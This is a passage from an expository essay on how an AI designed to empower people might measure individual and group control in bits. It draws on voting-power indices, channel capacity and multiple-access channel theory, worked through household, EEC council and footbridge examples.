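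Overlap also weakens the protection of a person's last bit. Suppose two people have 1 bit each. If only persons count and ξ = 1, nothing the other person gains can make up for reducing one of them to 0. Now add the pair as a third entry, with 2 bits because its goals are the combinations of theirs. The sum of terms starts at 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25. If a plan reduces one person to 0 bits and raises the other to 4, the pair also has 4 bits, and the sum falls to 1 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1.125. P therefore goes up and the AI would accept the plan, because the second person's gain is counted twice, once for that person and once for the pair, even though the pair includes the person who lost.

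### Fewer groups, or weighted ones

Counting only organised groups would keep the number of entries manageable. List's test would admit firms, courts, universities and states, and probably a union with officers and rules. But it would exclude villagers who dig a well together without forming an organisation, and such informal cooperation may be the only collective power that poor people have.

List proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate only if they are fit to bear responsibility for what they do, and a designer could add the same condition before letting an AI increase an organisation's control. A fit organisation can make moral judgments about its choices, has the information to do so, and controls what it chooses. List cites Pettit's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness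 throughout the company, yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. An AI that gave such a company more control would increase its power even though no one could be held fully responsible for how it was used.

Adding a short list of organised groups changes little under Heitzig and Potham's formula. If the household is the only group counted alongside the three residents, the terms sum to 2.25 when the owner decides, 3.06 when all must agree and 1.63 when everyone runs their own room. Counting only the residents gives the same ranking. This will often happen, because a group can usually do at least as much as any of its members and the formula is most sensitive to the weakest unit.

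The designer could instead give the household more weight, but the household's term would have to count more than 24 times as much as a resident's to move "all must agree" to the top. The AI would then leave all three residents with no control of their own in order to raise the household from 3 bits to 4. A smaller weight would make no difference in this example. The inequality aversion that protects weak individuals makes it hard to give a strong group moderate influence.

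Another drawback of counting only organised groups is that the number of entries changes whenever people found or dissolve an organisation. Under this formula any new entry lowers P, as it did with an extra resident. Suppose thirty workers with 1 bit each form a union with 2 bits. The sum of terms rises from 15 to 15.25, so an AI would rank the workplace higher without the union unless belonging to it gave each worker about 0.024 bits more. That requirement is small, but there is no good reason for it. A plain total has the opposite fault, since anyone could raise it by registering companies that duplicate control they already have.

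Giving each person a total weight of 1, divided between their own entry and the groups they belong to, would remove that incentive, because a new company would add no weight overall. But a worker who split her weight equally among herself, a union, a church and a sports club would keep a quarter for her own entry, so her personal losses would count for less than those of a colleague who joined nothing. Heitzig and Potham's axioms don't specify how to divide the weight, since they apply only to persons and treat them all alike.

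A designer may accept that groups have control but not that this control matters in itself. Such a designer can avoid most of these problems by including groups in the AI's model of the world but not in its objective. The AI would then predict what a union will do by modelling its rules and members, and count the effects on the workers' lives. It would need to model only the organisations that affect the outcome, and it would count nobody's control twice. In the shared home, it would credit each resident with 1.64 bits if the residents draw lots, and give no separate credit for the household's ability to choose any of the sixteen settings.

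## The case for counting each person's share in collective decisions

The third answer still counts only individuals, but it includes each person's say in group decisions. Each of the thirty workers would get credit for a vote on the union's four demands, and the union itself would not be counted separately.

On this view, a person can lose their say in a decision. If the union's officers stopped holding ballots, every worker would lose their say, including a worker who liked everything the officers chose afterwards.

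To apply this view, a designer needs to quantify each person's influence on a collective decision. Political scientists have had a measure of this since 1946, and it can be converted into bits, but the results sometimes pose problems for the view.

### How often one vote decides

The Penrose measure, written ψ (psi), is the probability that a voter would be decisive if all the other voters chose by tossing coins. A voter is decisive if switching their vote would change the outcome. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure when many people hoped that the new United Nations would grow into a world government, as Felsenthal and Machover recount in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004).

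Penrose started from a simpler quantity, r, the share of all possible votes in which the outcome goes the voter's way. But r mixes influence with luck, as Felsenthal and Machover explain in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), because even someone whose vote never matters is on the winning side half the time. A voter wins every vote in which they are decisive, a share ψ of the total, and half of the rest, so r = ψ + (1 − ψ)/2. Therefore ψ = 2r − 1, which is 0 for a voter who never matters and 1 for a dictator.

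The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, shows why voting weights are a poor guide to influence. In 1958 France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other countries cast exactly 11 yes votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Belgium was decisive when the others cast 10 or 11 yes votes. This happened when exactly two of the three large countries and the Netherlands voted yes, with or without Luxembourg, which covers 6 of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote.

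| Country | Votes | Penrose measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 0.313 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who independently reinvented Penrose's idea in 1965. It divides each voter's chance of being decisive (ψ) by the total for all voters, so the shares add up to 1. This is useful for comparing voters under one rule but misleading for comparisons across rules. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf index rose from 0.041 to 0.046, while its chance of being decisive fell from 0.0508 to 0.0498. An AI that used the index would record a gain for Ireland even though Ireland had lost influence.

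Banzhaf's best-known case was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index*, a mathematics exercise, gives the six districts' votes as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed to pass a proposal. Any two of the three largest districts had at least 59 votes, while one of them together with all the smaller districts had at most 56. The three largest therefore decided every vote, and North Hempstead, with 21 votes, had no influence, just like the districts with 2. A court found the board unconstitutional, and in 1996 a legislature with 19 single-member districts replaced it.

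The Shapley–Shubik index, a 1954 measure from game theory, estimates a voter's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves, rather than the voter's influence over the decision. One way to compute it is to line up the voters in every possible order and count how often a given voter's yes is the one that passes the proposal. In a committee of three, the index gives each member ⅓ under both majority rule and unanimity, while the Penrose measure gives each member ½ under majority rule and ¼ under unanimity.

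The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no prize to split, because the group either acts or doesn't, and the result applies to everyone. This is true of a household voting on its heating, since all three residents get the same temperature. The Penrose measure is therefore the better starting point for an AI concerned with how much say each person has. Researchers still use both measures. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies the Banzhaf index to the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, partly because the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence in bodies with a few big shareholders and many small ones.

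### The power to act, prevent and initiate

Coleman split voting power into three quantities. A body's power to act is the share of all possible combinations of votes in which a proposal passes. A member's power to prevent action is the share of the passing combinations in which that member could have stopped the proposal by changing their vote. Their power to initiate action is the share of the failing combinations in which they could have made it pass by changing their vote.

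The Council of 1958 had little power to act, since only 14 of the 64 possible combinations of votes passed a proposal. By changing its vote, France could have blocked the proposal in 5 of every 7 combinations that passed it, but could have secured its passage in only 1 of every 5 that rejected it. The Penrose measure is the harmonic mean of these two figures, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

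For a yes-or-no decision in the shared home, three possible rules compare like this:

| Rule | Power to act | Chance of being decisive | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 1/2 | Owner 1, others 0 | Owner 1, others 0 | Owner 1, others 0 |
| Majority | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| All must agree | 1/8 | 1/4 each | 1 each | 1/7 each |

Under "all must agree", each resident, who earlier scored zero, has a complete veto and a small chance of getting a change through. The value of this power depends on the status quo. A veto is valuable to a resident who doesn't want a camera in the hall, but it is a problem when the boiler needs replacing and one housemate won't pay. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) traced the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution to a low power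 to act. An AI that used only ψ for each resident could not distinguish a household that is good at blocking changes from one that is good at making them.

### Putting a vote into bits

A vote has to be measured in bits before it can go in the same entry as a door lock or a thermostat. The conversion below follows directly from the definitions and does not come from a published proof, but *Voting power* (Diskin and Koppel, 2010) had already expressed voting power in terms of information theory and defined the two quantities that the conversion produces.

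Treat one person's vote as the input to a channel and the group's decision as the output. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the probability of a yes outcome if they vote yes, minus the probability of a yes outcome if they vote no. Call this decisiveness b. In a simple majority vote with an odd number of voters n, where the others vote at random, the decision matches the person's vote with probability (1 + b)/2 and contradicts it with probability (1 − b)/2. The vote is thus a noisy binary channel, and its capacity is

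1 − H((1 − b)/2),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p.

With three voters, the other two split half the time, so b is ½ and the error rate is ¼. H(¼) is 0.81, so each voter has 0.19 bits and the three have 0.57 bits in total. If they chose their votes together, they could produce either outcome, so the electorate as a whole has 1 bit. In a large electorate, b is close to √(2/(πn)), and for small b the capacity is close to b²/(2 ln 2). Each voter then has about 1/(πn ln 2) bits, and the total stays near 1/(π ln 2), or about 0.46 bits, however many people vote.

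All this assumes that voters don't know how the others will vote. If a voter does know, the vote is worth 1 bit when it is decisive and 0 bits otherwise, for an average of b bits.

| Voters | Chance of being decisive | Bits each, others' votes unknown | Total | Total if each knew the others' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.0046 | 0.46 | 8.0 |
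| 1,000,001 | 0.0008 | 0.00000046 | 0.46 | 798 |

The totals in the last column exceed the electorate's single bit because several people can be decisive at once. In a two-to-one vote, either member of the majority could have reversed the result. Diskin and Koppel use "informativeness" for the uncertainty about the result that one vote removes on its own, and "control" for the uncertainty that remains once everyone else has voted. With random voting, these are the two figures in bits for a single voter.

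### Which figure an AI should enter

The choice between these figures can reverse what the AI does. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power gives the following sums for the three household rules, and the AI prefers the rule with the smallest sum. The last column uses their own measure of individual power, with "the proposal passes" and "the proposal fails" as the two possible goals.

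| Rule | Others' votes unknown | Others' votes known | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Majority | 2.63 | 2.12 | 2.67 |
| All must agree | 2.71 | 2.52 | 2.82 |

If the AI assumes that residents vote without knowing how the others will vote, it gives the decision to the owner, which is strange for a formula designed to oppose inequality. This happens because capacity falls with the square of decisiveness. Three residents whose votes each decide the outcome half the time get only 0.19 bits each, while an owner deciding alone gets a full bit. Majority rule scores higher than owner control only when ξ is above about 2.4.

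Entering b itself ranks majority rule first, but the resulting figure applies only if each resident knows the other two votes, and in a ballot only the last to vote can know them. It is better read as a judgment in hindsight about whether each person's vote mattered. If a designer took it literally, the AI would have a reason to break the secrecy of the ballot, because telling a resident how the others had voted would raise the value of that resident's vote from 0.19 to 0.5 bits.

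Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure, also ranks majority rule first, so it may already include much of what this third view would add. Under majority rule, each resident gets their way three times in four, whichever outcome they favor, and scores log₂ (2 × 0.75²) = 0.17 bits. When the owner decides, the others get their way half the time and score −1 bit each. The measure also assigns small shares a higher value than channel capacity does. In an electorate of a million people who vote by coin toss, having a vote adds about 0.0023 bits to a person's individual power, roughly five thousand times the vote's channel capacity.

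### Getting one's way by luck

Individual power can rise just because other people become predictable, a flaw that decisiveness avoids. Suppose one resident has no vote on the heating, and the two who do are equally likely to want it up or down. The voteless resident's individual power is −1 bit. If the other two start to turn the heating up every time, that resident's capability to have it up becomes 1 and to have it down becomes 0, so their individual power rises to 0 bits. Their decisiveness is zero in both cases.

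The political theorist Brian Barry expressed the distinction as an equation in 1980: success equals luck plus decisiveness. With random voting, luck is ½ and decisiveness is half the Penrose measure. Luxembourg got its way in 32 of the 64 possible votes of 1958, all by luck. If an AI's purpose is to give people control, it should not count luck as control. This is probably the best reason for counting a person's share separately instead of including it in individual power.

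Luck and power are harder to separate than the equation suggests. *Power and Luck* (2012) criticises how Barry and another theorist, Keith Dowding, distinguish them, and argues that their attempts show the limits of a rational-choice approach to power. In a household, for example, two lodgers might vote with the owner because they share her tastes or because they fear a rent rise. A calculation based on votes alone would attribute the owner's success to luck even if the lodgers voted out of fear, because the votes are the same in both cases.

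An AI that looked only at each person's share also could not tell people who always win from people who always lose. Suppose a town has 601 voters who always want one thing and 400 who always want the opposite. The first group wins every vote by 201, so no single voter is ever decisive and every voter's share is zero. The Penrose measure, which ignores how people actually vote, also gives them all the same figure, about 0.025.

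One reply is that a group can change its decision rule even if its voters stay the same. If three residents decide by majority and two of them always agree, the third is never decisive. If they draw lots for who decides, each is decisive a third of the time, whatever the others want. Under majority rule with independent votes, each is decisive half the time, so the lottery lowers everyone's chance of being decisive in that case, but it protects the third resident when the other two always agree. An AI can choose sensibly between the two rules only if its measure takes account of how the residents actually vote. If no such rule is available to a minority, the remaining question is whether its members are able to leave.

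### Voters who don't toss coins

The random-voting assumption greatly affects how many votes each country should get in an international assembly. In a country of n voters who each choose by coin toss, each has roughly a 0.8/√n chance of deciding the national result. If the country sends one delegate to vote as its majority wishes, a citizen's influence in the assembly is that chance multiplied by the delegate's influence. Penrose concluded that, for citizens to have equal influence, delegates should have votes in proportion to the square root of their country's population. A country of 400 million would then have ten times as many votes as a country of 4 million, instead of a hundred times as many.

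Banzhaf reasoned the same way in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968). He argued that the US Electoral College, in which each state casts a block of votes for president, gives citizens of large states too much power.

The square-root rule is right only if large electorates produce much closer results, in percentage terms, than small ones. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this on state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If people voted at random, the percentage margin of victory would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. The best fit was n^(−0.16), which is much closer to no shrinkage. The exponent was also nearer to 0 than to −0.5 for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe.

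They then removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's model requires. The model therefore fails because real votes are correlated. Voters respond to the same recession or scandal, or a whole region leans one way.

If margins hardly depend on the size of the electorate, a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly as 1/n, and votes in proportion to population are about fair. Suppose a forecast gives one side 52 per cent of a million votes, with a standard error of 3 points. The formula of Gelman and colleagues gives each voter about 1 chance in 94,000 of being decisive, compared with about 1 in 1,250 under coin-tossing. The voters' channel capacities add up to about 0.0001 bits under the forecast, compared with 0.46 under coin-tossing, so an AI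 that valued votes this way would assign almost no loss to abolishing the city's elections.

Felsenthal and Machover accept that the Penrose measure does not describe how much power known voters currently have over known issues. They defend it as a way to judge constitutions, which should not depend on who agrees with whom this year. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law. In 1995, the four largest members of the European Union had equal votes, although nobody supposed they had equal diplomatic weight.

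Gelman and colleagues accept ignoring passing loyalties. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is far from the political centre. But they argue that treating all voters alike doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still allow their votes to shift together.

An experiment reported in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some support for the indices in a different setting. People in supervised online chat rooms controlled blocks of votes and traded favours. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while other indices and plain proportionality did not. But the design deliberately removed most outside political forces, so the results are evidence about bargaining among a few players and do not justify coin-tossing as a model of millions of voters.

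For an AI that acts on real people now, the empirical criticism seems conclusive. But an objective based on observed voting patterns would give the AI a reason to keep electorates divided, because each vote is more likely to decide the result when the sides are evenly matched. In the forecast above, bringing the expected vote down from 52 to 50 per cent would raise each voter's chance of deciding the result by a quarter. A safer measure would depend only on the voting rule and the number of voters, as Penrose's does, but would assume that voters' choices shift together to a realistic degree.

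### Who writes the proposals

Voting power indices measure influence over whether a proposal passes, but someone must first decide what to propose. Critics raised this point about the European Union, where the Commission drafts the bills and ministers often reach a consensus before any formal vote. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the theory can combine several bodies into one composite rule, and that the informal bargaining is a series of straw polls influenced by the prospect of a formal vote.

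The first reply works for a simple gatekeeper. Suppose a change to the home needs approval from the owner and at least one of the two lodgers. The owner is decisive whenever at least one lodger says yes, which happens ¾ of the time. A lodger is decisive only when the owner says yes and the other lodger says no, which happens ¼ of the time. Under plain majority rule, each of the three was decisive ½ of the time, so the composite rule reflects the owner's advantage.

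It works less well when there are more than two options. Say the residents are choosing a holiday, and their rankings are as follows:

- Resident A: sea, mountains, city.
- Resident B: mountains, city, sea.
- Resident C: city, sea, mountains.

Suppose three residents of a household are choosing a holiday, and majorities prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. If they vote between two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the holiday, even though all three residents have equal voting power in both ballots. A household AI that arranged the votes would have this power, and no one could detect the problem from the residents' scores.

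Channel capacity can help here because a channel may have any number of inputs and outputs. We can treat the order of the ballots as one person's input and the holiday as the output, then measure that person's control over the holiday in bits. Most of the voting-power literature allows only yes and no for both inputs and outputs. Felsenthal and Machover found that this literature had almost always misdescribed even the United Nations Security Council, by treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto.

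### Blocs and delegated votes

People can increase their own share by voting together. In a co-operative of nine members who each vote by coin toss, each member is decisive 27 per cent of the time. If three of them agree to hold a private ballot and cast all three votes for its winner, each of the three is decisive 39 per cent of the time, and each of the six outsiders only 16 per cent. The outsiders can respond by forming two blocs of three. Each member is then decisive 25 per cent of the time, less than before anyone organised.

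This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Gelman's paper. Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How much does a vote count?*, had shown that simple majority rule gives the highest average decisiveness under random voting, and that coalitions lower it. An AI that helped its users organise could therefore raise their shares while lowering the average.

Delegation can create a bloc without any such agreement. Members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes to one another on the online platform LiquidFeedback, so some members voted on behalf of many others. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) considers the Banzhaf and Shapley indices as measures of these delegates' power, along with direct measures taken from the party's voting history.

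The same arithmetic applies if people let an AI vote for them. Suppose five residents decide by majority, and three of them hand their votes to one assistant. If it follows each person's separate instructions, each of the five is still decisive ⅜ of the time. If it casts the three votes together on its own judgment, it decides every vote, and the two residents who vote for themselves have no say. An assistant that predicts what each of the three wants would fall somewhere between these cases. If it misjudged all three in the same direction, its error would decide the result however the other two voted.

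## Whether a group's control is the sum of its members' control

When people decide by majority, they control one bit together, but their individual shares of control do not add up to that bit. If members' control always added up to the group's, the choice between empowering the members and empowering the group would matter much less, because any control an AI added to the members' total would increase the group's by the same amount.

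Two quantities need separate names. Joint capacity is the channel capacity from a group's combined actions to later states, with the members choosing together. For two people with actions A and B and a later state S, it is

joint capacity = max I(A, B; S),

where the maximum covers every joint pattern of behaviour, including patterns in which one person's choice depends on the other's. Summed empowerment is what results from working out each member's empowerment separately and adding the figures.

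The phrase "joint empowerment" could describe either quantity, and only the formula shows which one is meant. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) uses it for joint capacity, described as the empowerment of a team seen as "a single organism". This is never lower than any one member's own empowerment. Software agents trained with a bonus for joint empowerment, or with a related bonus for influence between pairs of agents, learned faster and succeeded more often on three cooperative tasks. But the agents all received the same reward, so the experiments can't show what happens to a member whose aims differ from the team's.

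### Five small cases

Unlike joint capacity, summed empowerment requires an assumption about what everyone else does when calculating each person's control. The table compares two assumptions for two residents who each have two actions, such as pressing a switch or leaving it alone. "At random" means the other resident takes each action half the time. All figures are in bits.

| What the two residents control | Each, if the other does nothing | Sum | Each, if the other acts at random | Sum | Joint capacity |
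|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate lamp each | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One lamp that either can light | 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |
| One lamp that flips on either switch | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two bulbs behind one shade | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 |
| A bridge that needs two builders | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Only the separate lamps give the same answer throughout. With the lamp that either resident can light, pressing always works, but if one resident doesn't press, the other still lights it half the time. That lowers each resident's control from 1 bit to log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. Each resident has the same control over the bridge, because refusing to work always prevents it and working produces it half the time.

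On many staircases, two switches control the same lamp, and flipping either one turns it on or off. If one resident flips their switch at random, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the other resident does. Neither resident then has any control over the lamp alone, but together they control one bit. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, analyses this case and calls that bit synergy, meaning information that the two actions carry about the result together but neither carries by itself. The lamp is a very clear example of a group controlling something that no member controls. But a resident who can see the other switch has a full bit of control, so the example also shows how much a person's control can depend on what they know.

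The sums in the third column are too high for the shared lamps because their entries contradict each other. Each resident is active in their own entry and idle in the other's. If both residents instead keep to one pattern of behaviour throughout, and choose independently, the figures obey a rule:

I(A; S) + I(B; S) ≤ I(A, B; S) ≤ I(A; S | B) + I(B; S | A)

The sum on the left measures what each action reveals to someone who doesn't know the other action, and the sum on the right measures what it reveals to someone who does. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Examples of MACs. Maximal Pe and zero-error capacity* prove the right-hand half. For two people, Capdepuy's formulas for synergy imply that the pair's figure lies exactly halfway between the two sums. The left sum, the pair's figure and the right sum are 0, 1 and 2 for the staircase lamp, and 1, 1.5 and 2 for the shaded bulbs.

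The left-hand half supports counting groups, because adding up each member's control, calculated without knowing the others' choices, can understate the group's control but never overstate it. The right-hand half is a reason for caution about counting each person's share, because shares calculated with everyone else's choices known can overlap, as they did for voters.

### Dividing one channel between two people

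Engineers face a similar problem when several phones transmit to one mast. They call this a multiple-access channel, and they describe it with a capacity region, which is the set of all pairs of rates at which two senders can reliably get their own messages through at the same time. Fawzi and Fermé (2022), in *Multiple-Access Channel Coding with Non-Signaling Correlations*, state the standard theorem, which they credit to Liao and Ahlswede. For senders who choose independently, the rates r_A and r_B must satisfy

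r_A ≤ I(A; S | B), r_B ≤ I(B; S | A), and r_A + r_B ≤ I(A, B; S).

The region contains every pair of rates that meets these limits for some pattern of sending, and every pair the senders can reach by alternating between such patterns.

The region is a square for the separate lamps, since each resident can send 1 bit whatever the other does. It is a triangle for the staircase lamp, because the two rates can't total more than 1 bit. The region for the shaded bulbs, which engineers call the binary adder, is between these two in size. An observer sees only whether the shade is dark, half bright or fully bright, so each resident can send at most 1 bit and the two together at most 1.5.

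The MIT notes explain how one resident can send a full bit while the other sends half a bit. The faster sender switches freely. A dark or fully bright shade then reveals the state of both bulbs, but a half-bright one, which appears half the time, doesn't show whose bulb is on. The slower sender therefore spreads a message over many rounds, with enough repetition that the observer can recover it from half of them. The observer then subtracts the slower sender's bulb from each round's brightness to find every choice the faster sender made.

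Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv's *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* applies this theory to agents that act in a shared environment. The agents' actions are treated as the senders' signals, and the next state of the world as what the receiver picks up. The paper studies two agents that take a single step from a fixed starting point and can see the whole result.

Unlike voting power, the region gives the third view, on which each person's share counts, a way to divide the pair's control into personal shares that add up to the total for independent choice. Any point on the sloping edge gives such a division, but the theory doesn't determine which point to use. For the shaded bulbs, the shares could be 1 and 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 each, and choosing among them is a question of fairness.

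The limits on each person's rate assume that the other's action is known, but a resident who acts at the same moment can't know it. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore define another region, in which each agent knows only a signal that both have received. With the staircase lamp, two residents who flip the switch at random have 0 bits each. If they follow a shared signal so that one leaves the switch alone on odd days and the other on even days, each controls the lamp half the time and has half a bit on average.

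### What choosing together adds

So far the residents have chosen independently, apart from taking turns. If the two who share the shaded bulbs each switch at random, the shade is dark 25% of the time, half bright 50% of the time and fully bright 25% of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. If they instead coordinate so that their bulbs match more often, with both on a third of the time and both off a third of the time, the three brightness levels are equally likely and the pair has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

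The gain is about 0.085 bits, while the residents' actions share only 0.082 bits of mutual information. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed this measure of coordination. They sampled channels with two actions per agent and four possible results, and the expectation held for most of them, with a few exceptions like this one. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity in their searches, but they haven't proved that it can't.

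In one of their examples, choosing together doubles the group's control. In household terms, a heating system goes up if both residents ask for more heat, down if both ask for less, and up or down with equal probability if they disagree. The residents have 0.5 bits of control between them if they choose independently and 1 bit if they choose together. A single resident never has more than 0.32 bits, even if the other's request is known, so their individual control can't add up to more than 0.64 bits. Cases like this are stronger evidence for group control than the staircase lamp, because giving each resident more information about the other does not raise the sum to the group's total.

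Whether a sum is accurate can depend on small physical details. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on a row of tiles where they could block each other but not share a tile. When the agents could only step left or right, the pair had exactly 2 bits, 1 for each agent, even when they started side by side. When they could also stay put, a pair that started side by side had 2.5 bits when acting independently and 2.58 when acting together. A pair that started two tiles apart had 3.17 bits either way. The agents could collide in some of the cases where the sum was exact, so an AI would have to run the calculation to find out whether the sum was accurate.

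It is less clear who benefits from the extra control. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that a shared signal unrelated to the agents' own purposes can't increase the information the agents themselves contribute. If the residents with the shaded bulbs use a coin flip to decide when to match, the brightness partly reveals the result of the flip, and the residents' own contribution stays at 1.5 bits or less. Capdepuy concludes that such a gain doesn't help the separate agents, though it would help a single agent with two limbs.

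This supports the claim that a group can have control beyond what its members have, and it also gives an individualist good reason to ignore the surplus. An AI that treated the household as one agent would value those 0.085 bits even though neither resident could use them to transmit anything.

### An AI that only passes messages

The result changes if the source of coordination has information about what each person is trying to do. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, study senders who share a channel. Before transmitting, each sender can exchange a limited number of bits with a go-between, which receives part of the sender's message and sends back a few bits of guidance.

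They prove that in a class of channels, the gain in the senders' total rate per bit of guidance grows without limit as the guidance shrinks towards zero. The class includes the binary adder, as well as channels with Gaussian noise, a standard model of radio, if at least two senders have power to transmit. The gain itself remains limited. With the shaded bulbs, it can't exceed 0.085 bits, however much the go-between says.

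The bulb example shows that the first bits of coordination add the most control. If two residents match 52 per cent of the time instead of 50, their actions share about 0.0012 bits, but the pair's total rises by about 0.019 bits, or sixteen times as much. At 50.2 per cent, the gain is about 170 times the shared information. Noorzad and colleagues show that, in a two-sender Gaussian example, the gain is at least proportional to the square root of the guidance when the guidance is small. A go-between allowed a hundredth as many bits could therefore still secure about a tenth of the guaranteed gain.

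In the Gaussian example, the gain was disproportionate when the go-between's guidance made the two senders' signals fit together. To give that guidance, the go-between has to compare what both senders want to say. When it only forwarded parts of each sender's message to the other, the gain was at most proportional to the number of bits.

Another sender can also do this job. Noorzad and colleagues describe three senders, one of whom has nothing to send. This third sender can't help in a single round of conversation, because it has to hear from the other two before it can reply. With two rounds, it can listen and then advise, and in some channels this brings the same steep gain. In theory, the senders may not even need to exchange messages. Fawzi and Fermé consider hypothetical devices, shared by the senders and the receiver, whose outputs are correlated but can't be used to communicate. These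 devices raise the total for the binary adder from 1.5 to at least 1.54 bits. Some of the correlations they allow are stronger than quantum physics permits, so this is a limit on what is conceivable and not a design.

These theorems concern long coded transmissions over a channel used repeatedly, and people running a boiler don't communicate that way. Still, the theorems are a reason to doubt that an AI that only passes messages has little influence over a group. The number of bits it sends is a poor guide to how much it changes what the group can do. A stricter limit would let it forward messages word for word but not compose advice based on several people's plans. The group would then lose the benefit of such advice.

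The choice of measure also determines whether an AI has any reason to pass messages. Joint capacity assumes that the members already coordinate their choices as well as they could. For the staircase lamp, it is 1 bit both before and after someone posts the rota of odd and even days, so an AI rewarded for joint capacity would gain nothing by posting it. Each resident's individual control, however, rises from 0 to half a bit. On this point, counting individuals works better even for someone who cares about groups, because it rewards the AI for making cooperation possible.

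### A bridge that needs two builders

Adding up Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power can also give the wrong total for a group. Suppose two neighbours can build a footbridge only if both work on it. If "bridge" and "no bridge" are equally likely goals for each, the measure calculates each neighbour's power as if the other helps half the time.

A neighbour who wants the bridge then gets it with probability ½, and one who doesn't can be sure of preventing it by staying at home. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, which is a limiting case because the theory requires some discounting, each neighbour's individual power is

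log₂ (1² + (½)²) = log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits.

This happens to equal the channel capacity in the table, but the two measures differ when the chance of help is not one half. The pair acting together can guarantee either result, so its power over the same two goals is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, compared with 0.64 for the two neighbours added up. Each neighbour's score averages the case that matters most to them, where both want the bridge and will certainly get it, with the case where the other neighbour is against it.

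The omission can change what an AI does. Imagine that an assistant has enough timber for either the bridge or two small rafts, and that each neighbour, working alone, would finish a raft six times in ten. A raft gives each neighbour log₂ (1 + 0.36) = 0.44 bits, which is more than the bridge does, so an AI that counted only individual people would hand out the timber for rafts. The pair, counted as one unit, would have 0.89 bits with the rafts and 1 bit with the bridge, so an AI that scored the pair would keep the timber for the bridge.

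As with the residents who drew lots, a better model of how people behave can raise the individual scores. If the neighbours live in a place where people usually help anyone who asks, each might turn up nine times in ten. Each person's power over the bridge is then log₂ (1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits, and even an AI that counts only individuals will prefer the bridge to the rafts. It would also have a reason to protect the custom of helping. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow social norms that make goals easier to achieve, although they have not analysed this formally.

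But the sum of the neighbours' scores is now 1.71 bits, well above the one bit the pair controls, because each neighbour gets credit for most of the same bridge. The sum equals the pair's power only when the chance of help is about 64 per cent. It understates that power when the chance is lower and overstates it when the chance is higher. A designer therefore can't correct the sum with a fixed allowance for teamwork, and the AI has to estimate how reliably these particular people cooperate.

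## Whether raising one party's control lowers another's

Control is rivalrous when one party can gain it only if another loses some. If three people share a car and an AI assistant reserves it for one of them at eight every morning, the other two can no longer drive to work. But an assistant that hands out timber for a bridge can give both neighbours something they lacked. If all control were rivalrous, an AI could never raise the total held by people, firms and states.

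### Is liberty conserved?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner made a claim of this kind about freedom, which he called the Law of Conservation of Liberty. On his definition, a person is unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible. A review of his book, Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), illustrates the law with home-brewed beer. Someone who puts a bottle in their own refrigerator becomes free to fetch it, while a neighbour becomes unfree to do so. The gain and the loss cancel, so brewing more beer doesn't change the total amount of freedom.

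If the law is true, nobody can defend restricting some people's liberty by claiming that it increases the total, so the only remaining dispute is over how liberty should be distributed.

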